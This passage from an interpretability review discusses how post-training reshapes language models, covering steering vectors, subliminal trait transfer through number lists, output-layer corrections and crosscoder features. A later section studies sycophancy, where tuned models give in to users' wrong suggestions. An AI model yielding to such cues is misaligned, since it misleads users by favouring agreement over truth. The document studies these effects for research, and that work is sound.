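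The study also helps estimate how much of a bias vector's gain on GSM8K comes from formatting. It used a language model to grade the answers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% before tuning. Sinii and colleagues, who required a boxed answer, measured 0.63% for the same model. Using 51.9% as the base score lowers the recovery of their vectors from 0.94 to about 0.81. This correction is rough because the prompts and decoding also differed.

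### When a model learns a steering vector by itself

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. A "teacher" model with the instruction "You love cats" writes lists of numbers. Researchers filter out anything related to cats and train another copy of the same model, the "student", on the lists. The student then tends to name cats as its favourite animal.

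*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this effect to a single vector. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar one. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. In the student, undoing the shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. The vector also predicted which traits would transfer, since across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the preferences that could also be produced by adding the teacher's vector to a model not trained on the numbers.

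The main experiments used rank-8 LoRA, so this looks like direct evidence that low-rank training can amount to adding a bias vector, but it is weaker evidence about full post-training. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, students learned the vector only weakly and inconsistently, and the preference did not transfer in any of the three models they tested. A model can therefore learn different things from the same data under low-rank and full training. The effect also depended on the optimizer, appearing with Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

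Learning a steering vector also doesn't always mean amplifying an existing feature. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors too, most of which have no particular meaning in the model, and the students still learned them. A vector changed the student's behaviour in a recognizable way only if it already had a clear meaning in the frozen network.

### What the output layer misses

If alignment mostly changes which words a model prefers, training only its output layer should reproduce most of it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this on Llama-2. They froze all the layers of the base model and trained a correction to its unembedding matrix to match the chat version's next-token probabilities. They call what the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

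The correction removed every toxic or unsafe answer on their tests, just as full alignment did. On mathematics and truthfulness it recovered only part of the gain:

| Model and test | Base | Output layer only | Chat version | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grade-school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 0.53 |
| 13B, grade-school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 0.62 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% | 0.94 |
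| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% | 0.67 |

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the correction fixes the model's method but not its addition. The problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry bought by the dozen. The base model adds up the three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it begins with "To find the total cost", multiplies each price correctly, and then adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model gets the sum right. The last-layer steering vector in Qwen promoted the same opening word, "To", with the same effect. Over many answers, Chen and colleagues found that the correction matched the chat model almost perfectly in the first few tokens and less well later.

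These results rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which alignment only changes the choice of words at the output, but they don't rule out the broader version. Changing the unembedding matrix changes how the final state maps to words, but not what attention and the MLPs compute before that. This experiment cannot show whether the missing part comes from re-gating units in those layers or from new computation.

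### Features that only the chat model seems to have

If post-training builds new features, the tuned model should contain some that its base model lacks. A crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both models, can search for them. It describes each activation as a sum of features from a shared list:

$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

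The strength $f_j$ of feature $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction for it. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features that appear to be unique to the chat model often are not. They trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. One cause is a penalty on the length of the directions, which can push a weak base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also represent a shared feature twice, once for each model.

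A crosscoder without this penalty found chat-only features that were mostly genuine. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. The researchers ranked the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model. To test whether these features matter, they added each half of the ranking separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of an answer, and adding the bottom half closed 6%.

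About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the special tokens that mark turns and roles. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the top half of the features. This fits Africa and Holmes's finding that a marker can come to control a behaviour when training also changes the weights.

Even these features may come from re-gating rather than new computation. Minder and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. They also saw some rescaling, since features shared by both models were generally stronger in the chat model.

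### A direction that post-training turns

Work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, gives more specific evidence of change. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied five model families and seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. For each bias, they computed a direction from the average difference in activations between cases where the model gave in to the cue and cases where it resisted. Subtracting this direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors caused by the cue, while subtracting a random direction corrected fewer than 5%.

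Base models rarely gave in, except for Qwen, whose base model gave in more often than its tuned version. The base Llama-3.1-8B gave in 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. To look for a trace of the bias in base models, Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts and tried to predict from their activations which prompts had misled the tuned model. They conclude that post-training amplifies the direction three- to fivefold and also reorients it. In the four families other than Qwen, the cosine similarity between the base and tuned directions was 0.04 to 0.10, so the two were nearly perpendicular.

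The amplification figure needs care because it compares how well the two directions predict the outcome, not their lengths, and uses a different baseline for each model. The base model's figure is its improvement over the same questions without the cue, while the tuned model's is its improvement over chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a user's suggestion scores 0.70 in base models and 0.83 in tuned ones, so the margin above chance less than doubles. For the other five kinds of cue compared, the scores are 0.54 and 0.73, so the margin grows nearly sixfold.

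The low cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a direction barely predicts anything in the base model, its estimate is mostly noise and will be nearly orthogonal to almost any other direction. The base Llama may also contain more of the mechanism than this direction captures. Its later layers could already turn the constant shift in *Many Biases, One Circuit* into agreement, so post-training may mainly have had to produce the shift.

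Most of this change seems to happen during instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues examined the OLMo-2 models released after each stage of training. Instruction tuning raised the share of questions on which the model gave in from 5.3% to 57.7%, and the directions after this stage already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the final ones. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed the directions much less. This is only one model, but the result matches those for the generators and the reasoning models, where constant vectors also accounted for less of what supervised training had changed.
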